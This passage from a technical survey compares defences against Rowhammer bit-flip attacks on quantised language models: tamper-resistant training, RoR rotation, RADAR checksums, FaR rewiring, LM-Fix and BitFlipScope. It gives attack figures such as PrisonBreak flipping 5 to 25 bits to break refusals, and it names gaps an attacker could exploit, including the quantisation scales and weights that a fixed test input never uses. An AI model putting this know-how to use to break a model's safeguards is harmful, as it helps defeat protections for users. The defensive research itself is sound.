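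*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) presents a tool that measures a model's behaviour throughout an attack instead of only before and after it, which should make such delays easier to see. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Developers have to decide on this before pretraining because they can't add it to a finished model.

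### What follows for bit flips

TAR supports the earlier estimate that developers have enough compute for adversarial fine-tuning of models this size. Its 750 updates took 60,750 passes, and eight GPUs were enough to run them. Training with a ten-step search for bit flips would take roughly a seventh as many passes, about 8,250, for the same number of updates.

Such training is much less certain to protect a large model against bit flips, because TAR's protection depended on which attacks the training simulated. An early version left out one type of attack, and that attack restored the model's biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of the attack to the training, the figure fell to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. A developer who trained a language model against one kind of bit-flip search would probably also have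 to discover which other searches still worked before training against them.

TAR trains the model against simulated attacks that are unlike bit flips, which change far fewer weights by much larger amounts. At a learning rate of 0.00002, one of those used in the simulated attacks, 64 steps can move a weight by about 64 × 0.00002 = 0.0013. Flipping the top bit in the earlier INT8 example moves a weight by 0.128, about a hundred times as far. But the overall change from bit flips is much smaller. If all 8 billion weights moved by 0.0013, the overall length of the change would be about 0.0013 × √(8 × 10⁹), or 115, compared with 0.64 for 25 such flips.

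Tamper-resistant training could make a model easier to damage with bit flips. Bit-flip searches target weights with large gradients, and Qi and colleagues found very large gradients in the TAR model when they trained it on the restricted subject. If its gradients are also large on ordinary text, each flip could do more damage than in the original model.

No published experiment appears to have tested a TAR model against bit flips. The nearest evidence is from *PrisonBreak* (2024), in which flipping 5 to 25 chosen bits broke the refusals of ordinary models from five public families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The attack succeeded on 80% to 98% of harmful requests when it could flip any bit, and on 69% to 91% with Rowhammer on a GPU, while the models remained generally useful. Since the TAR models are public, other researchers could run the same search on them and count the flips needed to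 break their refusals.

Adversarial training may prove more effective against bit flips than against malicious fine-tuning. Someone with a private copy of a model can train it for as long as they can pay for the computing, whereas a Rowhammer attacker is limited to the weak memory cells in somebody else's machine. A defence that raised the number of flips needed from 25 to several hundred might therefore prevent some attacks, although the flip rates that GPUThor achieved make this less likely.

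## Latency and storage compared with defences that need no training

A developer can increase the number of bits an attacker must flip without training the model. Liu and Chen proposed one such method, Rotated Robustness (RoR), in 2026. The developer measures a finished model and rewrites its weights once, and the model then does slightly more computation for every answer. Most of the overhead arises while the model is in service. The current version of the paper describes a different design from the one first posted in March 2026.

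### Why a rotation limits the damage

A layer of a language model multiplies a list of activations by a matrix of weights. Each position in that list is a channel, and each channel has its own row of weights. If a flip changes a weight by Δ*w*, one of the layer's outputs changes by

Δ*y* = *x* Δ*w*

where *x* is the activation in that weight's channel. The same flip therefore does more harm where activations are large, and language models tend to have a few channels with extreme values. In one layer of OPT-125M, a small older model, one channel reaches about 6 while those around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. Liu and Chen traced catastrophic one-bit failures in three models, and each flip had hit a weight in the most active or second most active channel of its layer. In Llama-2-7B, one such flip raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800.

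RoR spreads these large activations over many channels. Let *X* hold the activations and *W* the weights, and let *Q* be a rotation (more exactly, an orthogonal matrix, for which *QQ*ᵀ is the identity). Then

*XW* = *X*(*QQ*ᵀ)*W* = (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*)

The developer computes *Q*ᵀ*W* once and stores it in place of *W*. For each input, the running model computes *XQ* and multiplies it by the stored matrix. Apart from rounding, the output is the same as the original model's.

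With two channels, the simplest rotation turns a pair (*a*, *b*) into ((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2). Suppose the activations are 6 and 0.2 and the weights are 0.05 and 0.03. The output is 6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.306. After the rotation the activations are 4.384 and 4.101, the weights are 0.0566 and 0.0141, and the output is still 0.306. Now let a top-bit flip change one of the weights by 1.28:

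| Change in the output | Flip in the first weight | Flip in the second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Without rotation | 7.68 | 0.26 |
| With rotation | 5.61 | 5.25 |

The rotation reduces the largest error but makes the smallest much larger. RoR therefore removes the few places where a flip is catastrophic, which are the places an attacker looks for. It doesn't reduce the average squared error from a random flip. A rotation preserves the sum of squared activations, so the squares of the two errors add up to the same total in both rows.

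Rotating two channels gives only a small improvement. If a layer has 4,096 channels and the rotation mixes all of them equally, a single large activation adds 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its size to each channel. An activation of 6 then adds about 0.09 to each channel, and the flip that caused an error of 7.68 causes one of about 0.12 (ignoring the other activations).

Mixing every channel with every other takes time, so RoR does this only for the most active channels. In a layer with 4,096 channels, it may mix a quiet channel with as few as 31 others. To rank the channels, the developer runs 128 texts of 2,048 tokens through the model and records the largest activation in each channel. For a model with 7 billion weights, this run would take about nine seconds on one GPU at the speed assumed earlier.

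The ranking was essential. When Liu and Chen kept the same amount of mixing but assigned the channels at random, 100 chosen flips raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to about 181,000, compared with 5.31 when they used the ranking.

### Checksums, rewiring and a plain rotation

Liu and Chen compared RoR with three other methods that need no training. The oldest, *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021), detects damage with checksums. It divides the INT8 weights into groups, adds up the stored integers in each group to get a sum *M*, and keeps two bits that record whether *M*/128 and *M*/256, both rounded down, are odd or even.

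If a group's weights sum to 300, dividing the sum by 128 and by 256 and rounding down gives 2 and 1. A top-bit flip that lowers the sum to 172 changes these results to 1 and 0, so the first goes from even to odd and the second from odd to even. Any single top-bit flip changes the sum by exactly 128, so the check always detects it. Two flips in opposite directions would cancel out. To make such pairs hard to find, the program adds some weights and subtracts others according to a secret key, and builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory.

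When a group fails the check, RADAR sets all the weights in that group to zero. In the original tests, ten chosen bit flips lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.79% to 0.18%, and zeroing the failed groups of 512 weights raised it to 60.69%. The check made the classifier 1.8% slower in a simulation and needed 5.6 KB of storage. It is weaker against flips in lower bits, but on ResNet-20 an attacker who avoided the top bit needed about 30 flips instead of ten.

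Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024), in *Forget and Rewire*, present a method called FaR, which makes use of weights that do almost nothing. The program finds an important weight *w* and another weight whose input is nearly always zero. It copies *w* over the useless weight and sends half of the activation through each copy:

*xw* = (*x*/2)*w* + (*x*/2)*w*

The output stays the same, but an attacker has to damage both copies to do the same harm. In the original tests, on models with up to 334 million weights, attackers needed up to about four times as many flips. An attacker who knew the whole rewiring plan needed 1.68 times as many.

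FaR avoids training but still takes a lot of computation to set up. The program recalculates the gradients after every rewiring, and planning took 237 hours for the 334-million-weight model on a machine with four gaming graphics cards. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model twenty times as large on a billion tokens would take 29 GPU-hours, though on much faster hardware.

The third method, QuaRot-Had, also uses a rotation but mixes all channels without first checking which are most active. It comes from QuaRot, which rotates activations so that models lose less accuracy when stored in 4 bits. QuaRot was not designed as a defence.

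Liu and Chen wrote their own GPU versions of RADAR and FaR, so their results don't necessarily apply to the originals. For FaR, they also rewired only 0.05% of the weights to limit the slowdown, whereas Nazari and colleagues typically rewired 10% to 15% in each layer. The smaller share probably made FaR look less robust than it can be.

### How many flips each defence withstood

For the main test, Liu and Chen ran progressive bit search on each defended model, using that model's own weights and gradients. They stopped at 100 flips and counted a model as broken once its perplexity passed 100. The models in their detailed tests had perplexities between about 5 and 25 before any damage.

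All eight undefended models broke after 2 to 18 flips. With FaR, every model broke within 46 flips, and with RADAR every model broke within 100. The two rotations did much better:

| Flips needed to pass perplexity 100 | QuaRot-Had | RoR |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 40 | 79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 43 | more than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 | 99 |
| Five models with about 1 to 14 billion weights | more than 100 | more than 100 |

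Choosing which channels to mix, as RoR does, helped only in the three smallest models. In the larger ones, the plain rotation, QuaRot-Had, did as well, so an operator who already uses such a rotation for quantisation may already have much of this protection. Both methods also preserved the model's other abilities. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.5% of 400 MMLU questions correctly with RoR and 71.25% with QuaRot-Had, close to its scores with each method before the flips.

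The test with random flips used a bit error rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 15.7 million flips per trial in Qwen2.5-7B. Without a defence, this model broke in 34 of 1,000 trials, and its worst perplexity was 32,500. With RoR it never broke, and its worst perplexity was 8.43. The other three models broke only once or twice in 1,000 trials without a defence, so the absence of failures with RoR is weak evidence that it protects them. Their worst perplexities are more informative. Llama-2-7B's fell from 934 to 6.36 with RoR. QuaRot-Had did slightly better than RoR on all four models.

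RADAR did far more harm than the random flips, and all four models broke in every trial. At this error rate, about one in seven groups of 512 weights contains a flipped top bit, and RADAR sets the whole group to zero. This works when an attacker has damaged ten groups, but here it destroys a large part of the model.

Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows every detail of the defence and wants to reproduce a particular one-bit failure. The attacker needed two flips to get past RADAR, the second to make the checksum match, and one to six to get past FaR. With RoR, the attacker needed to change 1,906 to 12,197 bits, because the rotation turns an error in one original weight into small errors in hundreds or thousands of stored weights.

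These large numbers count the bit flips needed to recreate one specific error, but an attacker who only wants to break the model can choose a different one. In the rotated OPT-125M, recreating the original failure took 1,906 flips, while progressive bit search broke the model with 79. Liu and Chen state that their figures are not a lower limit for all attacks.

The result for the larger models also depends on one search method, which can miss critical bits, and on a limit of 100 flips, which is not many for an attacker with access to memory that is very prone to bit flips. All the attacks were designed to make the model predict text badly. We don't know whether a rotation would stop an attack like PrisonBreak, which makes a model obey harmful requests but otherwise leaves it working normally.

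### Time and storage on an H200

Liu and Chen measured the overhead of each defence on four language models with 125 million to about 12 billion weights, using an NVIDIA H200 GPU that handled eight requests at once. They separately timed reading a 2,048-token prompt and generating one token of the answer.

| Defence | Extra storage | Extra time to read the prompt | Extra time per generated token |
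|---|---|---|---|
| RoR | 0.097% to 0.584% | 5.2% to 14.1% | 0.5% to 9.8% |
| QuaRot-Had | 0.016% to 0.097% | 13.9% to 68.2% | 4.1% to 15.1% |
| RADAR | 0.049% | 2.2% to 4.9% | −1.4% to 130.8% |
| FaR | 1.4% | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |

Without a defence, Qwen2.5-7B would take about 11.6 seconds to read eight such prompts and write 300 tokens in answer to each. RoR would add 0.6 seconds, QuaRot-Had 0.8, RADAR 13.2 and FaR 16.6. Few users would notice the first two delays, but either of the last two would more than double the wait.

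RoR needs little storage because it keeps only six bytes per input channel: four for the channel's place in the ranking, one for how widely to mix it, and one for a sign. This comes to about 6.5 MB for Qwen2.5-7B. RoR also adds little arithmetic, about 0.56% of the main multiplication in a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs. The measured slowdown is larger because the GPU also has to rearrange the activations in memory and start extra small programs.

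RADAR's delay comes instead from reading memory, because this version reads all the weights a second time to compute the checksums. Reading already takes up most of the time needed to generate a token, since the GPU has to read nearly every weight from memory but does little arithmetic with each one. The original design avoids the second read by checking the weights as they pass into the processor's cache.

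An operator could also check less often. For Qwen2.5-7B, one full check takes about 44 milliseconds, so running it once a minute would use less than 0.1% of the GPU's time. If a check failed, the operator could reload a clean copy in a few seconds instead of deleting groups of weights. But users might receive bad answers for up to a minute.

The measurements also lower the break-even point with adversarial fine-tuning, which might take 320 to 350 GPU-hours for a similar model. RoR adds about 1.7 milliseconds each time Qwen2.5-7B generates one token for each of eight requests, or 0.2 milliseconds per token, so its added time reaches that total after five to six billion tokens. The earlier estimate of 700 billion tokens counted only arithmetic, but a GPU serving eight requests spends most of its time waiting for memory. Serving more requests at once would raise the break-even point.

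The workstation cards known to be vulnerable to Rowhammer have slower memory than the H200, so the overheads there may be different.

### Error-correcting memory, LM-Fix and BitFlipScope

Error-correcting memory protects everything stored in it, including the parts of a model that RoR does not cover. On an A6000 card, Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that it took up 6.5% of the memory, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%, and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It adds about as much running time as RoR and uses far more memory. It restores single bit flips exactly, but Lin and colleagues bypassed it in 2026. On the cards they attacked, one detected double flip stops every running program until someone resets the GPU.

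*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a model for damage by running a fixed test input through it. The operator chooses the input, runs it through the clean model once, and saves a reference of less than 1 KB from the final layer. The program later runs the same input again, and any difference from the saved result means that something has changed.

A longer test input catches more flips but takes more time. Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped single random bits 500,000 times in each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights, and checked for damage after every answer of up to 200 tokens:

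| Length of the test input | Flips detected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight and did not noticeably change perplexity. In a test on a 3-billion-weight Llama model, the check also caught every PrisonBreak attack, each of which used 5 to 25 flips.

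To repair the damage, LM-Fix compares each layer's output with a saved one to find the faulty layer, then finds the rows and columns that contain wrong weights. It recovers the original values from saved sums. Suppose one weight in a column is wrong, and the test input multiplies that weight by 2. If the saved sum for the column is 500 and the new sum is 244, the weight must be too low by (500 − 244)/2 = 128. LM-Fix adds 128, which reverses a top-bit flip in INT8. If several weights in the same column are wrong, it needs a saved sum for each and solves the equations together. It treats the stored bits as integers throughout, so rounding can't introduce errors.

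This method can restore up to 50 weights per layer and adds 1.9% to 5% to the model's memory use. For a model with 8 billion weights in bfloat16, 5% is 0.8 GB. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. The method suits an attack that flips a few dozen bits. At the error rate of Liu and Chen's random test, however, a single matrix of 16.8 million INT8 weights would contain about 40,000 flips, far more than the method can repair.

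A fixed test input also misses flips in weights it doesn't use, and *BitFlipScope* points out that an attacker who knows the input could choose those weights. For example, a model looks up one row of its embedding table for each token it reads, so 200 test tokens use at most 200 of the 128,256 rows in Llama-3-8B. A flip in any other row would have no effect on the test. The comparison also has to be exact, and different GPU code can round the same calculation differently, so an operator would need to run the test the same way every time.

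*BitFlipScope* can search for a damaged block without a clean copy of the model or stored reference data. The search can take as few as 64 forward passes in a model with 32 blocks, and 64 MMLU questions were enough to identify the damaged block in all four cases tested on the 3-billion-weight model. When two blocks were damaged, the program found the worse one, switched it off, and then found the other. It raised no false alarm on an undamaged model.

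Switching off a block restored only about four-fifths of the lost accuracy, whereas LM-Fix recovers the exact weights. The block search also finds only damage that affects the loss on its test questions. The experiments flipped bits chosen to do severe harm, which is easier for the search to detect. A flip that plants a backdoor might leave the loss unchanged, and a flip in the embeddings or the output layer is outside the blocks the program can switch off.

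### Embeddings, normalisation weights and scales

Liu and Chen's simulated attacker could change only the INT8 weights in the main matrices of each block. Judging by the number of random flips, these matrices hold about 6.5 billion of Qwen2.5-7B's 7.6 billion weights. Nearly all the rest are in the input embeddings and the output layer. The attack that keeps a model from ending its answers needs as few as three flips, all in the output layer, so RoR as tested would not prevent it. TrojBits, an existing attack that Liu and Chen mention, targets word embeddings.

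RoR also leaves the normalisation weights unprotected. Each one scales a single channel by a learned amount, and scaling before a rotation gives a different result from scaling after it, so RoR can't simply rotate these weights along with the rest. This may matter less, because Nazari and colleagues tried single flips in a random sample of RoBERTa's weights and found no vulnerable ones in the normalisation layers, although an attacker would search more thoroughly.

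The quantisation scales are a more serious gap. With one scale *s* for each output channel, the model computes

*y* = *s* (*x*₁*q*₁ + *x*₂*q*₂ + …)

where the *q* values are the stored integers. A rotation changes the activations and the integers, but the scale still multiplies the finished sum. If a flip in the scale's exponent changes it from 0.01 to 0.16, the output becomes 16 times too large whether or not the model uses RoR.

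Liu and Chen cite Flip-S, a 2025 attack that does this to vision transformers, and say that existing protection for critical bits does not stop it. Training a model to withstand flips only in its INT8 weights would not stop it either.

Protecting the scales separately should take little storage. A four-byte scale shared by 4,096 one-byte weights adds 0.1% to the size of the model, so two spare copies of every scale would add 0.2%. The program could use the value found in at least two of the three copies. RoR's stored data would need similar protection, because the tests also assumed that the attacker couldn't change the channel order or the signs.

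### No trained model in the comparison

Liu and Chen did not test any adversarially trained or fine-tuned model. They left out FlipGuard, for example, although Chen and colleagues had already published its results on random flips. Their study shows that a rotation protects INT8 language models better than their versions of RADAR and FaR, but not that it protects them better than training does.

Tahmasivand and colleagues call adversarial training infeasible for models with billions of weights, citing a 2024 paper on a defence for deep neural networks. That claim is too strong for fine-tuning, which might cost about $1,000 for a model with 7 billion weights. A fair test would be to fine-tune one of the larger models with clipping and simulated flips, run a new search for damaging flips on the fine-tuned model, and count how many it takes to push perplexity above 100. The search would need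 a limit well above 100 flips, because both rotations already reach 100.

A fine-tuned model with the same architecture runs in existing software, a practical advantage that a table of overheads doesn't show. A developer can harden the model once and give it to operators who take no precautions of their own. *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* argues that few operators have adopted hardware and system-level checks because these require changes to the whole platform. RoR requires fewer changes, but it still needs special GPU code in every protected layer.

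Rotation and clipping during training could also be combined, because the error from a flip is *x* Δ*w*, and rotation reduces the largest *x* while clipping reduces Δ*w*. If each made its factor four times smaller, the worst error would be sixteen times smaller. The developer would have to clip the rotated weights, since rotation changes their sizes, and check that the model still worked well with both.
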